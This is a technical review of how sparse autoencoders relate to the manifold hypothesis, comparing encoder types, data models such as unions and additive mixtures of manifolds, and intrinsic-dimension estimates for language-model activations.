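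Budd and colleagues then ask what the best autoencoder would be if it could use any affine function in each region. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each coordinate used. The best function in a region is PCA around the region's mean, keeping every direction whose variance there exceeds λ, because keeping such a direction reduces the squared error by more than the λ it adds to the loss. The best regions must balance compact clusters against directions with enough variance to keep, so the method resembles k-means with a local PCA added to each cluster.

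The number of directions kept can match the intrinsic dimension. If a circle of radius 1 is cut into 12 equal arcs, the variance within each arc is about 0.023 along the arc and 0.0001 across it. With λ = 0.001, local PCA keeps one direction per arc, matching the circle's intrinsic dimension of one. Over the whole circle, the variance is 0.5 in each of two directions, so PCA keeps both, matching the span dimension of two. Local PCA would also keep a second direction if the arcs were long enough, because longer arcs bend more, or if λ were small enough.

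Local PCA is at least as accurate as an SAE with the same regions and active counts, but its code is much harder to interpret because the first coordinate in one region is unrelated to the first coordinate in the next. In an SAE, a latent adds the same atom wherever it is active, so a researcher can collect the inputs that activate it and look for a common meaning. Sharing atoms also saves a lot of storage. If each region needed 64 directions of its own, the 32,768 atoms of the earlier example would supply only 512 regions, whereas an SAE can combine them in 10^200 ways. Budd and colleagues describe sharing atoms as giving up some accuracy for interpretability. Their theorem does not quantify this loss, and they leave finding the best autoencoder with shared atoms to future work.

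They illustrated the ranking with 100 points in a plane, 40 along a noisy horizontal line, 30 in a dense square and 30 along a noisy diagonal. They trained TopK SAEs with 80 atoms and k = 1 or k = 3, and compared them with three-cluster k-means and with local PCA, which adds one principal component to each cluster. The SAEs had a lower error than k-means and a higher error than local PCA. These results only weakly support the theory. The SAEs had a large advantage over k-means because they had 80 atoms and k-means had three cluster means. With k = 3, an SAE could in principle have reproduced every point in the plane exactly, so its remaining error came from imperfect training rather than a limit on its cones.

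### What the encoder can detect

For each input, classical sparse coding runs a separate search for the combination of atoms that best balances accuracy and sparsity. An SAE replaces that search with one linear layer and an activation rule. Like sparse coding, it assumes that activations are sparse sums of atoms, but it therefore also assumes that this simple encoder can identify which atoms are present. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study this second assumption through a latent's receptive field, the set of inputs on which the latent is active. A latent stands for one concept only if its receptive field contains the inputs with that concept and excludes the others.

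With ReLU, a latent is active wherever wᵢ · x + bᵢ is positive, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Both therefore suit linearly separable concepts, meaning those for which a flat boundary can divide inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

Hindupur and colleagues analyse a version of TopK whose scores have no separate biases. Doubling an input's distance from the centre doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so the active set depends only on the input's direction from the centre. Each latent's receptive field is therefore a group of pyramids with their tips at the centre, which suits concepts that lie at different angles. Budd and colleagues' version adds a bias to each score, so its regions need not meet at one point and the argument about angles no longer strictly applies. Both versions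 use the same k for every input, and Hindupur and colleagues infer from this that TopK also suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

They tested these predictions against their own encoder, SpaDE, which gives each latent a point in activation space, called a prototype, and activates the latents whose prototypes are closest to the input. The number of active latents can vary, but the latent values are always non-negative and add up to 1. Apart from the decoder bias, SpaDE's reconstructions are therefore weighted averages of the atoms, and they lie in the bounded region between the atoms rather than in an endless cone. Bhalla and colleagues describe this difference as treating concepts as points instead of directions.

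The first test used six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternating between distances 1 and 3 from the origin. Each cluster stood for a concept. The three far clusters form a triangle around the near ones, so a latent whose receptive field has a straight edge cannot be active on the whole of a near cluster without also being active on at least one far cluster. Hindupur and colleagues scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a cluster and nowhere else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a far cluster but no more than 0.5 for a near one. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 for both.

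TopK did only moderately well on both, although all six clusters lie at different angles. One likely reason is that the smallest k tested was 4, so several latents had to share each cluster. Using k = 1 would have been a fairer test of separation by angle. With more active latents, TopK's reconstruction error fell well below that of the other encoders because it had turned into PCA, using just two latents as perpendicular axes for the whole plane. These latents served as coordinates instead of detecting clusters. Hindupur and colleagues conclude in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025) that plots of error against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs.

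Preprocessing partly determines how often the problem of near and far clusters arises. Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to length one before training. The same scaling would move all six clusters onto one circle, where a straight line could separate any one of them from the rest. Scaling cannot help when concepts differ only in vector length, because it removes that information.

In the second test, Hindupur and colleagues placed five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, with roughly the same total variance, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. A k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster therefore gave the 6-dimensional one about 20 times as many active latents as it had dimensions. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters, and with some settings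 the number of active latents in SpaDE almost equalled the cluster's dimension.

BatchTopK, which this experiment did not include, loosens TopK's fixed limit by letting the number of active latents vary between inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports lower errors than TopK on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B at every k tested. After training, BatchTopK replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU. If Hindupur and colleagues are right, its receptive fields then have flat boundaries too, so it avoids the mismatch from TopK's fixed limit but takes on the one from flat boundaries.

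Hindupur and colleagues found similar results on trained networks. They trained a small transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and treated parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring its error below 5%. SpaDE's latents were also the most specific to single classes in a test on DINOv2, an image model, using its activations for photographs in ten categories. The SAEs in the image test had only 200 latents for 768-dimensional activations, so they were sparse but not overcomplete, and they may behave differently from the much wider SAEs used on language models.

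A more important limitation is that the concepts in these experiments were mutually exclusive. A point belonged to one cluster, a word had one part of speech and a photograph had one category. Under superposition, a latent has to detect its own feature whatever other features are present. Hindupur and colleagues expect their argument about receptive fields to hold for overlapping concepts but did not test this. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of encoder affects which clusters an SAE can isolate, but much weaker evidence about which encoder works best on the mixed activations of a large language model.

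### Smoothness, neighbours and coordinates

The loss adds up the errors on separate inputs, and no term in it compares the codes of nearby inputs. With TopK or JumpReLU, the reconstruction can jump. Suppose two latents have scores of 5.01 and 4.99, and only one place is left in a TopK code. A tiny change in the input can reverse their order, which replaces about 5 units of one atom in the reconstruction with about 5 units of the other. If the two atoms are perpendicular and have length one, the reconstruction moves by about 7. ReLU avoids these jumps because a latent's value falls to zero before it drops out, but its reconstructions still bend sharply where the set of active latents changes.

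Training does not arrange the latents in any order. Swapping latents 12 and 9,000, along with their encoder vectors, biases and atoms, leaves every reconstruction and the loss unchanged. If an SAE had one latent for each day of the week, Monday's latent would be no more likely to have an index next to Tuesday's than next to that of a latent for French verbs. Only the angles between their atoms, or the inputs on which both latents are active, could show which days are neighbours. Training may well produce such patterns if they help reconstruction, but it does not require them.

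An SAE also does not set aside a fixed number of coordinates for each concept. With JumpReLU's penalty, activating another latent lowers the loss if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, so a concept that varies in many directions can use more latents than a simple one. TopK fixes only the total number of active latents. Hindupur and colleagues' clusters each had to use all of them because only one concept was present at a time, but when several are present, 64 active latents could be split as 1 for one concept, 3 for another and 60 for the rest. The code does not record how the latents are divided among the concepts.

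## One surface, many surfaces, or a sum of surfaces

How well a collection of small cones fits a set of activations depends on how the activations are arranged. They might all lie on one surface, each might lie on one of several surfaces, or each might be a sum of points on several surfaces. An autoencoder has to meet very different requirements under these three data models.

### Three data models

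In the single-manifold model, every input x lies on or near one connected surface M, which has the same intrinsic dimension everywhere. In a union of manifolds, there are n surfaces M₁, …, M_n, possibly of different dimensions, and each input lies on one of them:

x ∈ M_ℓ, for some label ℓ from 1 to n.

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, require the surfaces to be separate. They point out that what is new is letting the surfaces differ in dimension, because separate surfaces of equal dimension already count as one manifold in the mathematical sense. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, let the surfaces overlap but require each one to flatten smoothly onto ordinary coordinates, which allows an arc but rules out a complete circle.

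In an additive mixture of manifolds, each input combines several surfaces. Leaving out the maps that place each surface in activation space, the definition that Bhalla and colleagues give is

x = sum of mᵢ over all i in S, with each mᵢ a point on Mᵢ.

S, the set of active manifolds, changes from input to input and is always much smaller than the full set of manifolds. They use this model as a concrete case to reason about and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

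The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. A ray consists of the points t·v, where v is a fixed direction and t ≥ 0 is the strength. The sum becomes t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + …, the same formula as in Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. The definition requires surfaces of finite extent, so each strength needs an upper limit. A concept can fade smoothly to nothing along a ray but not along a circle centered on the origin, because every point of the circle is equally far from zero.

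An additive mixture is also a union of manifolds, with one piece for each possible S, but different pieces can share component manifolds. For example, manifold 7 contributes both to the piece that combines manifolds 3 and 7 and to the piece that combines 7 and 12. A model that treated the pieces as unrelated would have to learn manifold 7 separately for every combination that includes it.

### A thousand circles

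Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and can represent 1,000 circles of radius 1. Each circle is centred at the origin and lies in its own randomly oriented plane. The table compares three ways inputs might use the circles.

| Data model | Circles active on an input | Local intrinsic dimension | Span of the active circles | Summed span of all circles in use | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
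| Single manifold | The same 10 every time | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Union | Any 1 of 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Additive mixture | Any 10 of 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 2,000 | about 2.6 × 10^23 |

If the same ten circles are active every time, ten angles locate any input, and a linear bottleneck of 20 units reconstructs it exactly. A continuous nonlinear code needs 11 numbers, one more than the intrinsic dimension, for the same reason that a single circle needs two. An SAE has no advantage over PCA here. It can reconstruct the input with 40 latents, of which 20 are active. It needs four atoms per circle, u, −u, v and −v, because latent values cannot be negative.

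If one circle is active at a time, the data are one-dimensional near every point, but the circles together span all 512 dimensions. If the variance is spread evenly, two principal components capture about 0.4% of it. Kvalheim and Sontag's result for separate surfaces still allows a one-number code, which would cut the 1,000 circles open and place them end to end along a line. The decoder's output would have to jump from one plane to another at 999 places. An SAE would need 4,000 latents, with two active for each input.

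Superposition suggests an additive mixture. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as the case where the dimensions spanned by the individual manifolds add up to more than the dimensions of the whole space. Here they add up to 2,000, and the space has 512. The active circles of any one input span at most 20 dimensions, but 20 principal components would capture only about 4% of the variance if it were spread evenly.

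A nonlinear bottleneck could do much better in principle. Yamaç and colleagues explain in their review of sparse coding that a linear code can distinguish all inputs if it has at least as many numbers as the most dimensions any two pieces span together. Two pieces with no circles in common span 40 dimensions, so 40 well-chosen numbers are enough without noise, though tolerating noise takes more. But the decoder would have to identify which of 10^23 combinations had produced those numbers, and the code would pack the circles into tighter superposition than the layer itself does.

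An SAE with 4,000 latents could reconstruct every input exactly with 20 active, if its encoder picked the right ones. However, the ten active circles also produce a false reading in each latent for an inactive circle, typically of about √(10/512), or 0.14. Across 1,980 inactive directions, the largest false reading is likely to be near 0.5. Genuine coordinates range from −1 to 1, so a single linear layer will sometimes produce a false reading larger than a small genuine one.

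Replacing the encoder with a careful search helps, but the standard guarantee for such searches doesn't apply to this example. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised search finds the right atoms for a manifold of span k if k atoms span it and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for one circle and 1/39, or about 0.026, for the sum of ten circles, where k is 20. But any 2,000 directions in 512 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.038, so no dictionary of that size can meet the limit for ten circles. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a search might still succeed on most inputs.

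The active count also depends on how many latents the SAE has. With 12 evenly spaced atoms per circle, each atom could represent a 30-degree arc. That SAE would have 12,000 latents with only ten active, and it would lose about 2.3% of the variance. So the same data can have an active count of 20 or 10, and in neither design are the active latents themselves the ten angles.

### Fixed and adaptive sparsity

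Lu and colleagues distinguish these codes by whether their sparsity is fixed or adaptive. With fixed sparsity, the same units carry information for every input, while adaptive sparsity allows the set of units in use to change. In their example of two two-dimensional surfaces, an adaptive code uses two units for each point, while a fixed code that gives each surface its own coordinates uses four.

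A bottleneck uses all its units on every input, so its sparsity is fixed. Giving each of the 1,000 circles its own pair of coordinates would take 2,000 units, nearly four times the width of the layer, and 1,980 of them would be unneeded on any given input. An SAE leaves those units at zero.

Lu and colleagues tested the difference on 500,000 points from three flat, four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. One model, a variational autoencoder, adds noise to its code during training and fills the units it does not need with pure noise. The decoder receives no information about which units carry signal on a given input, so training tends to shut a unit off for all inputs or for none. The variational autoencoder used 13 units on each subspace, close to the 12 that all three need together. Lu and colleagues designed their own model, VAEase, to avoid using the same units for every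 input.

The SAEs did adapt, but used between 7 and 11 units per subspace instead of 4. Even a TopK SAE with k = 4 used 10, 10 and 7 units in the three subspaces. These counts come from averages over all the test points in a subspace, so each point still had four active units in the TopK SAE, but different points in the same subspace had different ones. Adaptive sparsity lets an SAE change coordinates when the input moves to another surface, but also within a single surface, where no change is needed.

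### Evidence from unions of manifolds

The case for replacing one surface with several is strongest for images. A handwritten 2 can change gradually into any other 2, but changing it gradually into an 8 produces intermediate shapes that are neither digit. Brown and colleagues tested this with generators, networks that turn random numbers into images. They proved that a continuous generator fed from one connected region cannot produce a disconnected set of images. If classes of images are separate, several generators, one per class, should outperform a single generator that uses the same amount of compute.

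Using one generator per class improved a standard image-quality score, where lower is better, from 19.1 to 13.5 for handwritten digits and from 146.7 to 133.3 for small colour photographs in ten classes. Splitting the same images at random made both scores worse, so the gain did not come just from having more generators. Results were less clear on two other data sets. For house numbers, the random split did better than the split by class, but scores varied widely between runs. For photographs in 100 classes, the split by class did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images in each class.

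They also estimated the dimension of each class separately and found a wide range in every data set except the house numbers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites this variation as further evidence for a union of manifolds. Brown and colleagues showed why the variation matters using two artificial sets of 64,000 golden retriever images. They generated one set by varying all 120 of the generator's inputs, and the other by varying a single input with the rest set to zero. The estimated dimensions were 22 and 3, but the estimate for the combined set was 5, which describes neither. Autoencoders with bottlenecks of 22 and 3 produced much better images than a pair with bottlenecks of 5 each, though adjusting the widths in this way brought no improvement on real image sets.

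All of these tests used images. The model also gives each input a single label, which suits a picture of one digit better than a token whose activation may reflect its meaning, grammar and position in a sentence.

Sparse codes can find the pieces of a union without labels. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) take data on several flat subspaces through the origin and write each point as a combination of the others. They choose the combination with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to be sparse. A point in a plane can be built from only two others in the same plane, while building it from points elsewhere usually takes more or larger coefficients, so the non-zero coefficients tend to belong to points from the same subspace. They then connect each point to the points in its combination and separate the resulting network into groups with a standard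 clustering method. Unlike methods based on nearest neighbours, this one can link distant points in the same subspace.

The method needs the subspaces to be distinct enough. If their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they jointly span, it always picks points from the right subspace, provided the data span each one. A thousand planes in 512 dimensions fail this test, since 2,000 is more than 512. For subspaces that meet only at the origin, Elhamifar and Vidal prove a condition that depends on angles. When all data points have length one, it is enough that

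σ > √r · cos θ,

where r is the dimension of a subspace and θ is the smallest angle between it and any other. The number σ measures how well the data spread out within the subspace. It is 1 if the data include r perpendicular points, and near 0 if they almost lie in something flatter. For a densely sampled circle σ is close to 1 and r is 2, so θ has to exceed 45 degrees. Randomly oriented planes in 512 dimensions meet this requirement easily. If only one circle were active at a time, sparse subspace clustering could sort all 1,000 of them.

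The method can work even when the condition is not met. Elhamifar and Vidal used it to group tracked points in 155 videos by the moving object they belonged to. The subspaces had up to four dimensions and were always less than 10 degrees apart. The condition requires more than 60 degrees for four dimensions, but the method misplaced only 2.2% of points on average.

Offsets from the origin can cause a different problem. The parallel lines x = −1 and x = 1 are separate, but linear combinations of points on either line fill the whole plane. Requiring the coefficients to add up to 1 fixes this by keeping combinations of points from one line on that line. A circle of activations may well be centred away from the origin, so the same problem can arise there.

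None of this transfers directly to an additive mixture. With ten circles active, an input's combination of circles is almost certainly unique in the data set, so there are no other points from the same piece to reconstruct it from. Bhalla and colleagues note that the coefficients would have to extend across all the active manifolds, and that an input no longer has a single label. The atoms can be grouped instead, because atoms u and v belong to the same circle in every input where that circle appears, whichever nine others are active.

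### The argument that the assumption carries over

An SAE might therefore seem to keep the manifold assumption and apply it to many small pieces in place of one large surface. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The manifold assumption of a bottleneck has a local part, that near any input the data vary in only a few directions.
2. An SAE with k active latents reconstructs each input inside a flat piece of at most k dimensions, so a small error means that the input lies close to such a piece.
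3. Any smooth surface is almost flat over a short distance, so flat pieces can follow a curved surface.
4. Atoms add up, so separate groups of atoms can follow several surfaces at once.
5. Inputs that are close together on a surface activate the same latents, or change them only a few at a time.

If all five hold, an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found an additive mixture of manifolds and covered each with flat patches. Yamaç and colleagues take a similar view of neural networks in general. They start from sparse codes, in which each active set defines a flat subspace, and extend this to unions of curved surfaces. But they postulate this extension for ideal learning and do not derive it from a training loss.

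Their example of two lines crossing in a plane shows why the local part matters. A linear bottleneck with two units learns the whole plane, so it also reconstructs points on neither line. A model that learns the two lines reconstructs such points badly and can flag them as unusual. Both models reconstruct the data perfectly, but the second restricts much more tightly where data can occur.

The premises about flat pieces, short distances and addition are simple geometry, and an SAE satisfies them by design. The loss does not enforce the premise about neighbouring inputs, and the TopK SAEs in Lu and colleagues' test failed to settle on one set of latents even within a flat subspace. The whole argument depends on this premise, because without it the flat pieces need not join up.

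### The case against

Sparsity limits how many latents are active but does not constrain how atoms relate to one another. Suppose the layer represents 4,000 unrelated directions instead of 1,000 circles, and each input contains 20 of them, each at a fixed strength. The data are then isolated points, with an intrinsic dimension of zero. The right SAE for these data is the same size, with 4,000 latents and 20 active on each input.

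An SAE with one latent for each day of the week also reconstructs the seven days perfectly, whether they lie on a circle or along seven perpendicular directions with no order among them.

Under Bhalla and colleagues' definition, a ray is itself a manifold, so unrelated directions with variable strengths already form an additive mixture of manifolds. A defender of the carry-over argument could rely on this, but then saying that an SAE assumes a mixture of manifolds adds nothing to saying that it assumes a sparse sum of directions. If the manifolds have to be curves or surfaces along which a concept's value changes, sparsity provides no evidence for them.

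The objection is correct about the training objective. An SAE keeps only one part of the bottleneck's assumption, the limit on how many directions are available near each input. The activations themselves may still contain smooth surfaces, which an SAE might represent even though its objective doesn't require them.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Reconstruction error and sparsity are similar under both views, but the distances between activations can help distinguish them. If the seven days of the week are represented by perpendicular vectors of length 1, every pair is 1.41 apart, and the vectors span six dimensions once their mean is subtracted. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, they span two dimensions, with neighbouring days 0.87 apart and the most distant ones 1.95 apart.

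Interventions can test how a model treats activations that lie between those for known values. If the model uses a curve, moving an activation gradually along it should change the output gradually and in the right order. For example, the output should pass through Tuesday on the way from Monday to Wednesday. If the days were represented by unrelated directions, there would be no reason to expect this.

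Local intrinsic dimension is a weaker test. It is 10 in the mixture of circles, but an SAE with two perpendicular axes per circle needs 20 active latents. With 20 independent rays of varying strength, the local dimension and the number of active latents are both 20. A local dimension well below the number of active latents could therefore be a sign of curvature, but features that are either on or off, or whose strengths rise and fall together, would also lower it.

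Changing the size of the SAE should also help distinguish a continuous circle from a set of fixed directions. With one atom per arc, 12 atoms leave 2.3% of a circle's variance unexplained and 24 leave 0.6%, and adding more always reduces it further. If the data instead lie along seven fixed directions, seven atoms are enough and an eighth explains no more variance.

The last kind of evidence is which latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues expect a fixed group of latents that spans a manifold to be active together, and latents that cover separate regions of it to exclude one another, after allowing for how often each is active. Exclusion alone doesn't show that latents cover regions of one manifold, because seven unrelated directions for the days of the week would also exclude one another. Ordered overlap is stronger evidence, where the latent for one stretch of a curve is often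 active with those for adjacent stretches and rarely with those further away.

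## Whether activations have low intrinsic dimension

Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of activations from the distances between activation vectors, without training an autoencoder. Several studies of language models report values between about 5 and 40, in layers with hundreds or thousands of units. An intrinsic dimension of 40 would mean that 40 numbers are enough to locate an activation among its neighbours. The way the estimators work gives good reason not to take the reported values quite literally.

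### Estimating dimension from near neighbours

The number of data points within a given distance of a point grows with that distance, at a rate that depends on the dimension. Doubling the distance takes in about twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2^D times as many on a surface of dimension D. If D is large, most of a point's neighbours are therefore at almost the same distance from it.

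TwoNN, an estimator that Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only two distances for each point, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. Suppose the points have even density on a surface that is almost flat at this scale. Once r₂ is known, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball with 1/t of that radius has 1/t^D of the volume, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ satisfies

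P(μ > t) = t^(−D).

If D is 1, half the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. If D is 20, about one in a million does. The average natural logarithm of μ is 1/D, so the estimate from n points is

D̂ = n / (log μ₁ + … + log μₙ).

For example, if four points have ratios of 1.02, 1.04, 1.05 and 1.10, the logarithms add up to 0.203 and the estimate is 4/0.203, or 19.7.

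The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel (2004) uses the K nearest neighbours of a point x. If Tᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, then

D̂(x) = [ (1/(K − 1)) · (log(T_K/T₁) + … + log(T_K/T_{K−1})) ]^(−1).

With K = 4 and distances of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00, the average logarithm is 0.059 and the estimate is 17. Researchers usually average the logarithms over all points before inverting, which gives the TwoNN formula when K = 2. A third estimator, GRIDE, compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th. This makes it less sensitive to noise in the shortest distances, but it requires the surface to be flat and evenly sampled over a wider region.

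All three estimators assume that neighbours are close, which is hard to achieve in high dimensions. If 1,800 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the nearest one to the centre is typically about 0.7 of the way to the edge. Bringing it within a tenth of the radius would take about 10^20 points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* tests TwoNN and MLE on artificial manifolds of known dimension and finds that both underestimate it, and that the error grows sharply as the true dimension rises. The margin for error is also small. The average logarithm of μ is 0.05 in 20 dimensions and 0.016 in 64, so the typical gap between neighbour distances is 5% in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

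### Measurements in language models

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) found that the estimated intrinsic dimension of activations rises and then falls through the layers of image classifiers. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found a similar rise and fall in large transformers trained on proteins and images. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025) found that the estimated dimension of several language models peaks in the middle layers, where the models could first handle complex linguistic tasks.

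*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replicated the peak in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of which the earlier study had not covered. It applied TwoNN to the residual-stream vector of each input's last token. Baroni and Cheng worked on both studies, so the replication is not independent. However, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, from a different group, also reports a rise through the early layers in three models, each given 10,000 Wikipedia prompts.

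The estimated dimension depends heavily on the input. Baroni and colleagues got their highest values from 100-word passages, followed by 18-word sentences and then sentences of 8 to 13 words. They also compared sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses. From around the middle-layer peak onward, the nested sentences with "that" had a higher estimated dimension in all six models. Length and vocabulary were almost identical within each pair, so the estimate seems to respond to how a model processes a sentence. This makes the estimate useful for comparisons but doesn't show that its absolute values are accurate.

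Mabrok's *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated intrinsic dimension in six smaller models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with layers 768 to 2,048 units wide. It used about 1,800 vectors per layer, from every token position in Wikipedia passages. The TwoNN estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, which is 1 to 3% of the layer width. The MLE estimates peaked between 23.1 and 29.8 and fell to between 11.2 and 17.4 in the final layer. Mabrok treats the similar peaks as support for a smooth low-dimensional manifold in every model. But the samples from all six models came from the same kind of text and were about the same size, and either could make the estimates more alike.

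The widest survey, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vectors in 28 open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions and simple template tasks. Most estimates fell between 5 and 37, in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. The estimates rose and fell across layers most clearly in the vectors that each layer's feedforward block (MLP) adds to the residual stream, and changed more gradually in the residual stream itself. On the multiple-choice questions, the peak often came at or just before the layer where the right answer became readable, though Joshi and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. Prompts that share a template vary in fewer ways than ordinary text does, so the task probably accounts for some of the low dimension.

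Nearly all of these studies compare the last tokens of many prompts. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead compared all 1,024 tokens within a single prompt and averaged the result over 2,244 prompts. They also found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the early to middle layers. Shuffling the tokens raised that peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowers the estimate for last tokens. Both results can hold because Viswanathan and colleagues measured how tokens differ within a text, while Cheng and colleagues measured how whole texts differ. A layer's intrinsic dimension therefore depends on which vectors are included.

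### The test on token embeddings

An intrinsic dimension estimator returns a number even if the data don't lie on a manifold. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) therefore introduces a statistical test that can reject the hypothesis. The paper applies the test to token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to each token in its vocabulary before any layer processes the text.

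The test counts how many other tokens lie within radius r of a chosen token. On a smooth manifold of dimension D, this number grows roughly as r^D, so its logarithm plotted against log r is a straight line with slope D. This holds only for radii smaller than the manifold's reach, beyond which curvature distorts the count. The null hypothesis is that the embeddings lie on a manifold with at least a certain reach, and a significant change in slope within that distance rejects it.

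Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, called a fiber bundle, which allows a surface to have some thickness. In a thin rod, for example, the volume within a distance r of an interior point grows as r³ while r is smaller than the rod's width, and as r after that. The slope may therefore fall as the radius increases but may not rise, so a significant rise in slope rejects this hypothesis as well.

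| Model | Tokens tested | Manifold rejections | Fiber-bundle rejections (small + large radius) | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 + 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 + 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 + 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 + 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand. Its significance level is also one in a thousand, so chance alone would produce a similar number of rejections if the tests were uncorrected. Robinson and colleagues report p-values that account for multiple testing. The smallest for each model lie between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, and even uncorrected values that low would be unlikely among 50,000 tests. This is strong evidence that each vocabulary has at least some irregular points, but the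 exact counts are less reliable.

A rejection can also mean that the surface bends sharply, rather than that it has a corner or a crossing. The reach is hard to estimate, and Robinson and colleagues chose a value by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. Their other argument against a single manifold is that the local dimension varies too much. In GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have a dimension of 20 or less at small radii, and another quarter have 531 or more. This variation counts against one connected manifold, but a union of manifolds with different dimensions would also produce it, with irregular points where the pieces meet.

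The result does not automatically carry over to deeper layers, because a layer can remove a corner by folding or flattening its input, and a ReLU can put a corner into a smooth curve. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the irregularities persist into the output of almost all transformers in a broad mathematical family. However, the theorem applies to many output positions taken together. For Mistral 7B, with a context of 4,096 tokens and a median dimension of 48, it requires at least 97 positions. An SAE usually reads one position at a time, and the theorem does not establish that the set of vectors at one position has irregular points. A trained model might also be one of the exceptions.

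Mabrok argues, by contrast, that the layers after the embeddings organise activations into a smooth manifold. His evidence is that dimension estimates are more consistent from the first layer onward and that small neighbourhoods are very nearly flat. Both observations could hold even if the manifold hypothesis failed as it did for embeddings, because a surface can be flat around most points and still tear or cross itself at a few. Running a version of Robinson and colleagues' test on deeper layers would be more informative.

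### What the estimates respond to

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* proves that most network layers cannot raise the dimension of data, which is hard to reconcile with the middle-layer peak. Estimates rise in language models and in image networks, where they rise even within a single class of images. The paper concludes that the usual estimators do not track the true dimension, not even as an underestimate with a steady bias.

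That conclusion is more secure for image networks than for the last token of a prompt. The last token's vector at one layer depends on the earlier tokens' vectors at the previous layer as well as its own. If every prompt ended in a full stop at the same position, all the last-token embeddings would be the same point. The next layer could spread them out using information from the preceding words. This would not contradict the theorem, which applies to the state of the whole sequence.

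The paper also raises a simpler objection to dimension estimates for language models. Text consists of discrete symbols, so the set of possible prompts and the set of activation vectors they can produce are both at most countable. A countable set has dimension zero in the strict sense. An estimated dimension of 20 can therefore only describe how the points are arranged at the distances sampled, much as a dotted line looks one-dimensional from far enough away.

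The paper finds that in the early layers of the three language models, near and more distant neighbours move away from a point by similar amounts, so the ratios between their distances approach 1. For example, two neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.1 give a dimension estimate of about 10, and adding 10 to both distances raises it to about 110. The vectors also get longer, but doubling every vector would leave the ratios unchanged, so longer vectors matter only if they come with new differences between prompts. A measure of how evenly variance spreads over the principal directions rises steeply and then falls through the layers, in nearly the same way as the dimension estimates. The paper suggests that the estimators mostly pick up this spread of variance. If so, the middle-layer peak is real but reflects the span of the activations more than the number of coordinates on a surface.

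Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the estimated dimension also depends on the number of different words in the sample. Nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each type and 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

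They explain the reversal by counting neighbours. Vectors for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster. Suppose a sample has N vectors and n different final words, each appearing N/n times, and GRIDE compares the distances from each vector to its (K/2)-th and K-th nearest neighbours. If K is smaller than N/n, both neighbours can belong to the same word as the original vector, and the estimate describes how context changes that word's vector. If K/2 is at least N/n, both must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how the words are arranged. The switch begins at n = N/K. With 10,000 vectors and K = 128, GRIDE compares vectors for the same word in a sample with 25 nouns, a mix of the two cases with 100 nouns, and vectors for different words with 250 nouns.

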